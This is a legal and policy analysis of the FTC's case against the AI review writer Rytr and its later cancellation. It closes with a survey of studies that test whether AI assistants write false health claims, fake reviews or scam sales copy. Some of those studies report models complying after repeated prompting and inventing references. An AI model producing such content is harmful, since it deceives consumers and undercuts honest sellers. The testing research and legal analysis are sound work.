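One subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of more than one every 70 seconds. Another generated over 83,000 for various packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie, and hundreds more for unnamed garage door companies. A fourth signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address.

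It is hard to think of an honest explanation for these cases. No ordinary customer needs garage doors repaired in 13 cities, and a business cannot honestly review itself as a customer. The totals may overstate the activity somewhat, because a single request could return three versions and the FTC did not say whether it counted each one. But even divided by three, the December figure would be about 13,000 requests for reviews of replica goods.

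A more serious weakness is that the FTC did not report how many people in total used the review option. Rytr claimed on its website that the whole service had more than eight million users, so the 630 heavy users may have been a tiny fraction of its customers. The FTC also gave no figures for people who generated only one or two reviews, who are the most likely to have been honest.

The FTC also did not allege that anyone had published any of these reviews or that a consumer had read one. This surprised Kelley Drye because the FTC usually combines a means-and-instrumentalities count with a charge alleging the underlying deception. In Applied Food Sciences, for example, the FTC alleged that customers had used the company's study to market products to consumers. The lack of any published review became a main argument in the dissents and in the FTC's 2025 decision to cancel the order.

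### Deception and unfairness

The first of the complaint's two counts was for means and instrumentalities. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given users the means to generate "false and deceptive" content for consumer reviews. As in the Applied Food Sciences case, the count included no allegation about what the company knew.

The second count was for unfairness, and it concerned Rytr's own conduct. The FTC alleged that Rytr had offered a service "intended to quickly generate unlimited content for consumer reviews" and had itself created false content. The agency addressed each part of the unfairness test:

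- **Substantial injury:** Fake reviews lead people to spend money on products that disappoint them, and honest businesses lose sales to those that cheat.
- **Whether consumers can avoid it:** The reviews look so authentic that people can hardly tell them from real ones.
- **Benefits:** The public gains nothing from a service that generates unlimited false reviews.

The FTC based the last point on a sweeping claim that the review option had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". It inferred from the design that a tool that turned a few words into any number of detailed, convincing reviews was likely to be useful only for posting fake ones.

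The complaint formally relies on this claim only for the unfairness count, but the claim also mattered for the first count. In the punchboard cases, courts had held suppliers liable for products whose main use was unlawful. If Rytr's tool had a substantial honest use, the FTC would have needed another basis for liability, such as proof that Rytr knew what particular subscribers were planning.

The FTC could not use its new rule against fake reviews, which the commissioners had adopted unanimously in August 2024. Smith (2024), Truth in Advertising's legal director, pointed out in *The Growing AI Conundrum* that the rule was not yet in effect when the agency brought the case.

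### The case for holding Rytr liable

The FTC invited public comments on the settlement and answered eight of them in December 2024. Four commenters supported the case and four opposed it. The opponents argued that the agency was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. In its replies, the FTC (2024) majority stressed that the tool had been designed to work with "almost no input". Unlike a word processor, which adds no facts to what its user types, the tool produced reviews that did not reflect any real customer's experience, so they would have been fake if anyone had posted them.

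The majority also wrote that the complaint and order were "narrowly focused on the facts of the case" and did not mean that every company offering to generate reviews would violate the FTC Act. It would presumably have treated a tool differently if the tool had asked customers detailed questions and used only their answers.

Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organization, argued more fully in its comment that a review is meant to tell other shoppers about the writer's own experience, and Rytr's form hardly asked about it. To produce an honest review, a user would have had to delete most of the model's details and add real ones, which leaves little reason to use the tool. Rytr did not encourage such editing. An archived page from May 2022 promised "candid testimonials and reviews" in "four easy steps" that did not include editing.

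Consumer Reports slightly overstated the tool's limits when it said that users could not add their own details. The FTC mentioned keywords and phrases among the possible inputs, so a dog owner could probably have typed "less shedding" as the title. But the model could still have added other details that were false.

Truth in Advertising argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy help with their own honest reviews, while fake reviews can be very profitable for a business. It also noted that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. This argument is persuasive about users who paid for unlimited output and generated thousands of reviews, but less so about others, since the review option came at no extra cost with a service that people had many other reasons to use.

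#### Harm without a published review

Consumer Reports argued that the FTC did not have to prove publication, because the FTC Act covers practices likely to cause injury as well as those that have already caused it. Gellman and Regina support a similar approach to the first count, because neither court required proof of actual harm.

It is reasonable to infer from the usage figures that users published some of the reviews, because it is hard to see why anyone would generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods without intending to post any. There is also evidence that published fake reviews do harm. Consumer Reports cited an experiment by Which?, a British consumer organization, in which artificially boosted reviews and ratings made people significantly more likely to choose a product that Which? advised against buying. But the FTC could have strengthened its case considerably by matching even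 one of Rytr's outputs to a review on a public website.

#### What Rytr knew or should have known

Consumer Reports argued that a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that its product may deceive consumers, and that Rytr met even a stricter standard because it actually knew. It based the claim about Rytr's knowledge on the records of subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews for similar products, including the subscriber whose email address matched the name of the reviewed business.

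The argument that Rytr had actual knowledge is doubtful. The FTC described what was in Rytr's records but did not allege that any employee had looked at them. LeadClick's staff, by contrast, had discussed the fake news sites in their messages. The argument that Rytr had reason to know is easier to support. Rytr offered the form, so it could see how little users entered about their experience and could realize, without inspecting any account, that the model was making up the rest.

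Consumer Reports also argued that Rytr should have watched for abuse and limited how many reviews one user could generate, at least for the same product. It compared the case with nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005, in which the FTC had faulted companies for not protecting consumers against foreseeable attacks by outsiders. It also cited the case against Neovi, the online check service. On this theory, a company must take precautions that are worth their cost, but it does not have to prevent all misuse. A limit on reviews of a single product would have cost little and inconvenienced few honest users. The comparison with Neovi is imperfect because fraudsters had actually drawn checks on other people's accounts, so nobody had to infer the harm.

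Consumer Reports thought the tradeoffs were more complicated for general assistants than for Rytr. It asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, D.C., and ChatGPT wrote them. Consumer Reports considered this a significant risk and saw "a strong case" for at least some safeguards. But it thought the provider of a general assistant would have to anticipate far more kinds of misuse, and that restrictions could also block valuable uses, of which Rytr's review option had few.

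### The consent order

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by another 3–2 vote. The *Decision and Order*, issued on December 16, 2024, required no payment. Its main provision prohibited Rytr from advertising, promoting or selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating consumer reviews or testimonials. This ban was broader than the complaint because it would also have covered a tool that based each review on a real customer's detailed answers.

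The rest of the order covered compliance. Rytr had to give copies of the order to its managers and collect signed acknowledgments, file a sworn report after one year, and notify the FTC within 14 days of certain changes to the business. It had to keep records of its revenue, staff and customer complaints for five years. The FTC could interview employees who agreed to speak and could pose as a customer to check what Rytr was selling. These obligations were to last for 20 years, or longer if the government sued Rytr for violating the order, but they ended after about a year.

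Some supporters wanted stronger terms. Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024) reports that the federation and two other groups asked for remedies that would make AI companies restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to break the law. For Rytr, they suggested blocking prompts written to produce reviews in bulk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for impact assessments and records of training data. The FTC considered its ban broad enough and said the center's proposed requirements would go beyond the scope of the case.

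The ban depended on what a service was dedicated to or how Rytr promoted it, which left a gap that blocking prompts would have closed. The order did not mention the other 42 kinds of text. Writing for SIIA, a software industry association, Lekas observed in *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that a subscriber could just as easily use the "Email" option to write a fake review. He asked what separated the review option from the others and warned that the FTC's reasoning could threaten generative AI in general.

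The majority's best answer would be that Rytr had set up the review option for one kind of text, which was nearly always false, whereas people use an email writer for many honest purposes. That is a real difference in design, and it resembles the distinction the punchboard courts drew between a device made for unlawful lotteries and one that could merely be used for them. But the order only stopped Rytr from offering fake reviews as a product, and Lekas was right that the model could still write them.

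The order also did not cover the options that a health seller would be most likely to use, including product descriptions and Google search ads. Truth in Advertising said Rytr's advertising tools might help honest businesses. These tools could also produce false health claims, since a model that adds "the shedding has been reduced" to a shampoo review might add a claim of pain relief to a description of turmeric capsules.

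The FTC's argument about reviews is hard to apply to these options. A review written without any information about a customer's experience is almost certain to be false, but a product description may be accurate, and the seller can check it against the evidence before publishing it. The FTC could not plausibly have said that a tool for writing product descriptions had no legitimate use. To hold Rytr liable for a seller's cure claim, the FTC would have needed evidence that the model itself had supplied the false claim, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know what the seller was doing.

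## Rytr in 2025: why the FTC set its order aside

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, about a year after making it final. Ferguson had become chairman in the meantime, and the Commission took most of its reasoning from the two dissents of September 2024. Ferguson's dissent dealt mainly with the means-and-instrumentalities count, while *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) dealt mainly with unfairness. Each commissioner joined the other's statement.

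### Pencils and word processors

Ferguson accused the majority of treating a product as illegal merely because someone might deceive people with it. He pointed out that people can also deceive with pencils, paper, smartphones, word processors and billboards, and that Congress cannot have meant to ban those. Rytr's tool could help a customer draft an honest review or a business write a false one.

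Nobody in the case disputed that the maker of a general-purpose tool, such as a pencil, is not liable merely because someone could misuse it. The court in *Hamilton* had already refused to let the FTC ban every device that "may be used" for a lottery. But the majority had alleged that the "likely only use" of Rytr's tool was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Truth in Advertising similarly argued in its comment that people bought the tool specifically to fabricate reviews. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's model also added factual claims that the user had not supplied.

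Ferguson accepted the legal rule behind the majority's argument but disagreed about the facts. He "might agree" with the decision to bring the case if the tool had no legitimate use, or almost none, because courts had upheld orders against punchboards on that ground. But he thought the tool had an obvious honest use, since writing a short, thoughtful review is hard and a first draft makes it easier. He also thought that if the tool was good only for deception, the FTC should have been able to find at least one published deceptive review.

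Ferguson went too far in saying that the complaint contained no facts to support the majority's conclusion. The complaint described how little information the form asked for, quoted details the tool had invented, and gave figures for the heaviest users. But it contained nothing about the other users, and Ferguson did not cite any honest users either. A trial would have had to establish what people mostly used the tool for.

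### Sony and Grokster

Ferguson supported his position with two Supreme Court decisions on copyright. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers were using it to copy television programs. The Court held that selling the recorder did not violate copyright law if the product was capable of substantial lawful uses. Patent law has a similar rule for parts that a buyer could use either to infringe a patent or for something else. Ferguson argued that Section 5 should treat a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses the same way.

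*Sony* helps Rytr less than it first appears to. Ferguson cited recording broadcasts as the recorder's unlawful use, but the Court accepted that people mainly recorded programs to watch them later, and held that this was fair use. The recorder's main use was therefore lawful, whereas the majority denied that the main use of Rytr's tool was lawful.

The *Sony* test also protects suppliers more than the test in the punchboard cases does. Under *Sony*, Peerless might have been allowed to sell its blank boards, since customers could also have used them for other games. Before applying *Sony* to Section 5, a court would have to explain why a copyright rule should displace a decision about the FTC Act.

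*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people commonly used to copy music and films without permission. The software also had lawful uses, but the Court held that its distributors could be liable because they had intended to promote infringement. For example, they had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music. Ferguson drew a general principle from the case: the law does not punish a supplier for innocent conduct that happens to help a wrongdoer.

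Under *Grokster*, however, a supplier can be liable for promoting an unlawful use without knowing what any particular customer plans to do. The FTC could have relied on this if Rytr had advertised fake reviews, but Rytr promised "candid" ones. The FTC alleged that Rytr intended the service to produce unlimited reviews, but that is not the same as intending them to be false. On the evidence in the complaint, *Grokster* favors Rytr.

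Ferguson was not consistent about how much a supplier must know. He first wrote that the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will violate Section 5. He ended the same discussion by writing that the government must at least show that the defendant "knew" it was participating in a violation. His comparisons with aiding and abetting support the stricter standard, because criminal law requires intent and tort law requires actual knowledge. The difference matters to a software company whose records contain signs of fraud that no employee has read. In 2025 the Commission chose the "reason to know" standard, which is easier to prove. It quoted *Grokster* once, through Ferguson's dissent, and did not mention *Sony*.

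### Drafts and published reviews

Holyoak objected that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews. A user could edit a draft or throw it away, and the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted one. She thought the option to request up to three versions showed that Rytr expected users to read and compare them before posting.

A business that wants many fake reviews has a reason to ask for three versions, because varied reviews look more genuine. The heaviest users also worked so quickly that they are unlikely to have edited carefully. Holyoak noted that the FTC had not said how long most of these users took, and that the 630 subscribers with more than 100 reviews might have generated them over months or years. But she conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

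That concession weakens her argument that the harm was only speculative, because Section 5 also covers practices that are likely to cause harm. Her objection is more convincing as a criticism of how the FTC prepared its case.

Holyoak also argued that a false first draft can help an honest writer. A dog owner might not think to mention shedding until the model's draft includes the claim that the shampoo has reduced it. The owner then remembers that the dog has been shedding more, corrects the sentence and publishes a more useful review. This helps other shoppers and honest businesses whose customers would not otherwise have written anything.

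This can happen, but the tool does not have to invent an answer. It could ask whether the shampoo had affected shedding, which would give the writer the same idea without putting a false statement into the text, where a careless writer may leave it. The benefit also depends on users correcting the drafts, and neither the majority nor Holyoak knew how many did.

Her criticism of the remedy is stronger. She thought a ban on every kind of review service went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, and the ban did cover more than the conduct challenged in the complaint.

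### The First Amendment

Ferguson also thought the case threatened free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power over the things people need to speak, as well as over what they say. He cited Supreme Court decisions striking down limits on campaign spending and a tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Rytr's product helped people "speak, quite literally", so he thought the government's power over it should be similarly limited. Under the majority's theory, he wrote, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review in it, or Adobe Photoshop because someone had used it to fake a celebrity endorsement.

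The main counterargument is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that advertising qualifies for protection only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. The court in *Regina* had rejected a similar defense of fictitious list prices. A fake testimonial that a business posts about its own product is misleading commercial speech, so the FTC can prohibit it. Ferguson's examples differ because the spending limits and the tax applied to speech whether or not it was true.

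This answers the objection fully for a seller who publishes fake reviews, but only partly for a company that sells a writing tool, because banning the tool also stops honest people from using it. An unpaid customer's honest opinion of a shampoo is not advertising, and the Constitution protects it more strongly than an advertisement. A ban would have blocked very little protected speech if almost every review from Rytr's tool was fake. But if many customers were using it honestly, a court would probably ask why the FTC had not required something narrower, such as a form that used only the customer's own details.

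The constitutional question therefore depends largely on the same unknown fact as the dispute over lawful uses. The objection would be weaker for a tool that only wrote advertisements for sellers, because all its output would be commercial speech.

### The Commission's reasons for cancelling the order

The White House prompted the review. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. The plan directed the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also directed the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration, as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains.

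The FTC Act allows the Commission to cancel an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In its order setting aside the Rytr order, the Commission relied on the public interest and did not identify any new fact about Rytr. The Commission would normally have had to notify the company of its reasons and give it 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived this procedure.

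The Commission compared the complaint with the three situations in which a supplier may be liable and found that it fit none of them. It concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, so the order could not protect consumers and any burden it placed on innovation was undue.

The Commission found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, or that anyone had used a false review. This is the most doubtful step in the order's reasoning, because the complaint did allege that Rytr's service produced false content.

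**An inherently deceptive service.** The Commission wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged an honest use, "creating an editable first draft of a review", and cited paragraph 7. In that paragraph, the FTC had written only that the service generated genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. The paragraph does not mention editing, and the majority had expressly denied that the tool had any significant legitimate use. The Commission was entitled to find that denial unconvincing, but it was wrong to say the complaint had conceded an honest use.

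The Commission accepted that Rytr's records showed some users generating hundreds or thousands of reviews. But it found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that these users had published the reviews or were using them to violate Section 5. This criticism is correct as far as the complaint's wording goes.

It is less clear that the facts were insufficient. A company has reason to know something when it has facts from which a reasonable company would infer it, and a customer's generating thousands of reviews of its own business is such a fact. The Commission also seems to have changed its test while applying it. It stated the rule as knowledge of what a customer *will* do with the product, but then looked for knowledge of what customers had already done. It did not explain whether usage records could ever be enough if the FTC also alleged that the company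 had looked at them or should have.

The Commission found that the unfairness count failed because the complaint did not show that substantial injury was likely or that the harm outweighed the benefits. It saw a benefit in the allegation that the tool wrote "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which the majority that issued the complaint had meant as a danger. Speed helps an honest reviewer, but a genuine-sounding review benefits the public only if it is genuine. The Commission criticized the majority for offering no evidence that the tool lacked legitimate uses, but it also offered no evidence that people were using the tool legitimately.

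### Whose statement is a model's output?

The Commission cited paragraph 8 of the complaint when it found no allegation that "Rytr itself" had created deceptive material. But in that paragraph the FTC had alleged that Rytr's service generated reviews with specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, and that the reviews would almost certainly be false for the users who published them. In paragraph 17, the FTC alleged more directly that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". The Commission's description is therefore accurate only if text written by Rytr's model does not count as something Rytr created, and the Commission gave no argument for that.

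Holyoak concluded in 2024 that any misrepresentation in the generated text was the users' and not Rytr's, because users chose the tone, decided whether a review would be favorable, and decided whether to revise or post it.

What the FTC must prove depends on whether the false details are Rytr's own statements or the user's. If they are Rytr's, Rytr resembles Regina, which compiled the misleading price lists that its dealers repeated, and the FTC would not have to show what Rytr knew about any subscriber. If they are the user's, Rytr is more like the maker of a word processor, and the FTC must show that Rytr knew or had reason to know what the user was planning. The distinction also affects whether Rytr's liability is direct, because Swindle and Holyoak both thought that a supplier is directly liable only for its own misrepresentations.

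The FTC added to the confusion in 2024 by describing the same conduct in two ways. In the means-and-instrumentalities count, it alleged that Rytr had given users the means "to generate" false content, which implies that the user generated it. In the unfairness count, it alleged that Rytr had created the content. The first count would have been clearer if it had alleged that Rytr wrote false reviews and supplied them to businesses.

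Holyoak's argument works for the choices that users made. If a user types that a shampoo reduces shedding and asks for better wording, the claim comes from the user. But the user in the FTC's example typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and chose a convincing tone. The model added the claim about reduced shedding. When Marketing Architects invented a satisfied customer for its client's diet pill, the FTC treated the invention as Marketing Architects' own deception, even though the client had commissioned the advertisement. Deception does not require intent, so Rytr could not answer this comparison by saying that its employees had never seen the text.

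A better objection is that a draft does not yet deceive anyone. The person who asked for the shampoo review knows whether they own a dog. In *Winsted*, the supplier was liable even though most retailers knew its labels were false, because shoppers did not. But those labels were false whoever sold the underwear, whereas "As a dog owner" is true of only some users. A cure claim is more like the labels. If turmeric capsules do not cure arthritis, a sentence saying they do is false no matter who publishes it.

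Treating the output as Rytr's statement would not have saved the count in 2025, because the Commission described the first situation as one in which sellers *use* the deceptive material, and the complaint contained no example of use. Evidence of use would be much easier to supply than evidence of knowledge, however, because the FTC would only need to find published reviews that matched text Rytr had supplied.

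### The weight of the set-aside order

Only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, took part in the decision, and they voted 2–0. The FTC has five seats, but Trump had fired the Democrats Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and Holyoak had left for a federal law enforcement post, according to *Transcript*, Lima-Strong's (2026) report on a Senate hearing. Ferguson had already rejected the case in 2024, so only Meador's vote was new.

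No court has ruled on either the original order or its cancellation. Nobody has contested the facts, because Rytr settled the first time and agreed to the FTC's proposal the second time. The 2025 proceeding also had no one to argue for keeping the order or to point out what paragraphs 8 and 17 alleged. Holyoak had complained in her dissent that the FTC was using a settlement to advance a theory that a court would probably reject. The 2025 decision vindicated her, but it is also weaker because no court has tested it.

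A court deciding a similar case would interpret Section 5 for itself and would not have to follow the order. It might still find the order persuasive, particularly on the need for some kind of knowledge when a product has lawful uses. The Commission listed "at least" three situations, so it did not rule out others. Still, the order is a formal agency decision and the clearest guide to how these two commissioners would approach another writing tool.

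### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC is still pursuing fake reviews. On the day it cancelled the Rytr order, it announced that its staff had sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations of the Consumer Review Rule (Mondaq's *FTC Issues First Wave Of Warning Letters Under New Consumer Review Rule*). The rule took effect on October 21, 2024.

The rule treats a review as fake if the reviewer does not exist, has not used the product, or misrepresents the experience. Businesses may not write, buy or sell such reviews. They also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or have insiders post reviews without clearly disclosing their connection to the company (National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026)). A business that buys or spreads a fake review is liable if it knew or should have known it was fake, and each violation can cost up to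 $53,088, according to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*.

The first cases under the rule were against businesses that used fake reviews to sell their own products or services. In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. Ferguson (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the company relied on one study, which it had sponsored. The study was too small and too short, lacked proper randomization and tested only one of the company's products. Employees had allegedly written some of the reviews, and some customers had received refunds or discounts for leaving five stars. Meador joined the statement, so both commissioners who had set aside the Rytr order supported strict treatment of false health claims and fake reviews when the seller was responsible.

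In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised fictitious local repair businesses across the country and posted five-star reviews for them. Rytr's garage door subscriber appeared to be preparing something very similar. In October, the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which allegedly paid rideshare drivers to write some of its reviews.

The FTC did not use the rule in another October case, against the passport service GovAssist, although it alleged that many of the company's reviews were fabricated. Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that the rule's provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold them, and the complaint did not identify who had done so. That limit would also be a problem in a case against an AI provider. Rytr would probably argue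 that it sold subscriptions to a tool and that its users created the reviews.

### The FTC's position in 2026

Ferguson confirmed his view of AI tools in August 2026, when he said that the previous administration had targeted AI applications just because they had a "potentially illegal" use, and that his FTC had abandoned this standard to focus on false claims (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). His statement, like his dissent, describes the 2024 complaint inaccurately, but it leaves little doubt about his enforcement priorities.

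His remarks in September were about a different problem, AI agents that had gained access to outside computer systems. He said he would resist describing agents as having wills of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). Applied to writing tools, this would mean that nobody could escape responsibility by blaming the model, but it does not settle whether the company that built the model or the user who gave the instruction is responsible for a false claim.

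In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Under the proposal, an AI company may be deceiving its users if it secretly steers outputs toward goals they did not ask for. Hallucinations, or errors that a model makes up, do not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5, because they result from technical limits rather than design decisions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026)). An AI provider could cite this if its model invented a health benefit. But the proposal concerns what companies lead their own users to expect, not consumers who later read a seller's advertisement. It also fits Rytr poorly, because a tool that asks for almost no information has to make up the rest by design.

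The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected to the proposal on First Amendment grounds, arguing that it would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. Ferguson, whose Commission now faced this objection, had raised a similar free speech objection to the Rytr case.

#### Means and instrumentalities since the Rytr decision

The same two commissioners have continued to use the doctrine against suppliers of health claims. In June 2026 the FTC and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes standards of care for clinicians. They allege that its guidelines contain false or unsubstantiated claims about the safety and effectiveness of transition treatment for minors, and that clinicians repeat them to families. The complaint accuses WPATH of "furnishing of the means and instrumentalities" of deception, according to Frankfurt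 Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC and 4 States Target Transgender Care Organization Alleging False Advertising*.

The charge is consistent with the Rytr decision because the FTC can argue that WPATH, which wrote the guidelines itself, supplied deceptive material. WPATH answers that its standards are professional guidance, not consumer advertising. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia support WPATH and warn that the FTC's theory could reach guidelines throughout medicine (Mondaq's *State Amici Warn FTC-led Suit Against WPATH Could Reshape Clinical Guidelines Oversight*).

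The suit also shows that commercial claims can be hard to separate from protected speech. In May 2026, before the FTC sued, Judge James Boasberg temporarily halted its investigations of WPATH and the Endocrine Society. In the second case, he wrote that the agency might be targeting "disfavored speech and advocacy" instead of commercial fraud (The Advocate's *Trump officials were so extreme in transgender health case*).

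The FTC has been more cautious about writing the doctrine into a rule. In December 2024 it decided not to go ahead with the means-and-instrumentalities provision it had proposed for the Impersonation Rule, even though it had added a knowledge requirement. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether online platforms should do more to prevent advertisements that impersonate businesses or government agencies. Its questions cover platforms' tools for generating advertising copy, and what knowledge or participation should make a platform liable (Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation*).

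The FTC has not proposed any wording, and a rule limited to impersonation would not cover an ordinary cure claim. But the notice shows that Ferguson's FTC is willing to consider holding a company responsible for advertising that its tools help others produce. The platforms also display the advertisements and earn money from them, whereas Rytr only returned text to its users.

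## Tests of AI assistants asked to write false health claims

The FTC cancelled the Rytr order partly because the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, how its subscribers were using the reviews it generated. How a general assistant responds to requests for false claims partly determines what its provider has reason to know. Researchers have published many tests of these responses, but most concern health disinformation in general, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Few use advertising copy for supplements or homeopathic products. *CLINIC* (2025), for example, includes homeopathy, but only to test whether medical models agree with a user who believes in it.

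When a seller asks for copy, an assistant can do three different things with a cure claim:

- It can repeat a claim that the seller supplied.
- It can add a claim that the seller did not supply, as Rytr's model did when it wrote that a shampoo reduced shedding.
- It can rewrite the seller's claim in lawful terms.

Most of the tests measure the first behavior. Several studies give indirect evidence about the second, and one measures something close to the third, but it uses an advertising platform's rules instead of US health law.

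### Repeating a false claim

The most useful recent test of consumer assistants is by Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. Over four days in November 2025, they submitted the same 90 prompts to six assistants through the public interfaces, each in a new conversation. The prompts covered six false claims, two of them about cures: that alkaline diets cure cancer and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19.

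Thirty prompts asked for the disinformation directly, and 60 asked for it indirectly. Two reviewers coded the responses independently and never disagreed. They counted a response as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact. Refusals, corrections and texts with a clear disclaimer did not count.

| Assistant | Model | Disinformation, direct prompts (of 30) | Disinformation, indirect prompts (of 60) |
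|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | GPT-5 | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | 14 | 52 |
| Grok | Grok 4 | 19 | 35 |

Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT both ran OpenAI models, yet Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. The model versions differed, so the gap may come from the models as well as from each company's safeguards. Either way, a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model cannot assume that the developer's test results apply to its product. Gemini's results show that testing only direct requests could also mislead a provider.

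The prompts came from a 2023 test by Bradley Menz and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2024, that also included the alkaline diet claim. Claude rejected every request in that test too. ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, wrote some of the disinformation when asked directly, but their successors did not in 2025. Copilot rejected every direct request in 2023 but not in 2025. A provider's knowledge of its assistant can therefore go out of date when the provider changes the model.

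*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) reports another test, run in early 2025 on models that are now old. The researchers asked seven versions of GPT and DeepSeek to write statements supporting misleading health claims, with 50 requests for each. The models complied with 126 of the 350 requests at the first, direct attempt. After up to three more attempts, even the most resistant model had complied with 35 of its 50. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because a few of the topics, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, have no clear answer.

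The researchers also asked for two references from peer-reviewed journals to support each statement, and 336 of the 600 they received were invented. In an advertisement, an invented study would be a separate deception, like Marketing Architects' claim that its client's diet pills were "proven".

#### Unfamiliar falsehoods and dishonest sales

Most claims in these tests are well-known myths. Sellers are more likely to ask for marketing copy about a new product that the model has no information about, and they may sincerely believe the product works. Models seem to refuse much less often when the false claim is unfamiliar.

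Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, instructed ten models to promote 540 fabricated claims and write articles supporting them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 refused three times, and the other eight models never refused, for a total of 16 refusals in 5,400 requests. The claims covered eight subject areas, and each put something in the wrong category, which is usually less dangerous than promising to cure a disease. The same models might well refuse to promote a fake cancer remedy. But the result suggests that Claude's good scores in the health tests come from safeguards against recognizable medical falsehoods, not from a general unwillingness to write untrue things.

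Models do not reliably refuse to take part in dishonest selling either. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models by asking them to play a seller who takes payment in advance for goods that will never arrive. Another model played the buyer. Across 1,200 conversations, eight of the ten played the seller almost every time, although the instructions described the scam plainly. Nobody lost money and the goods were not health products, so the study is limited evidence about cure claims. But it suggests that a model may write false advertising even if it refuses to say that vaccines cause autism.

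#### Compliance despite correct information

A model may write a false claim even when it can identify the claim as false. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The models could match the two names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked them to write misinformation that made sense only if the names belonged to different drugs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 each complied with all 50 requests, and one of the two Llama models complied with 47. When the prompt said the model was allowed to refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32.

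Those models are also old, but *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (November 2026) reports a similar gap. Models could identify breaches of research integrity when asked to look for them, but did not always refuse the same requests. They refused more often when the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, encouraged them to consider the norms of responsible research first. In both studies, a short instruction made a substantial difference, so at least some precautions would cost a provider very little.

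The style of the seller's material may also matter. Researchers at Mount Sinai ran more than a million prompts through nine models to see whether they would accept false medical claims in hospital notes and social media posts (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*). According to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, the models accepted about a third of the claims, but only 9% of those in casual language and 46% when the same claims appeared in formal clinical language.

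This is a particular concern for supplement copy because sellers often have material that looks scientific. The published green coffee study, for example, described a randomized, double-blind trial in the usual journal format. If a seller had pasted it into an assistant and asked for an advertisement, its format would have given the model little sign of a problem.

### Assistants customized by another business

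A seller may use a copywriting service that another company built on a general model. That company writes the model's standing instructions, and the model's developer may have no direct contact with the seller.

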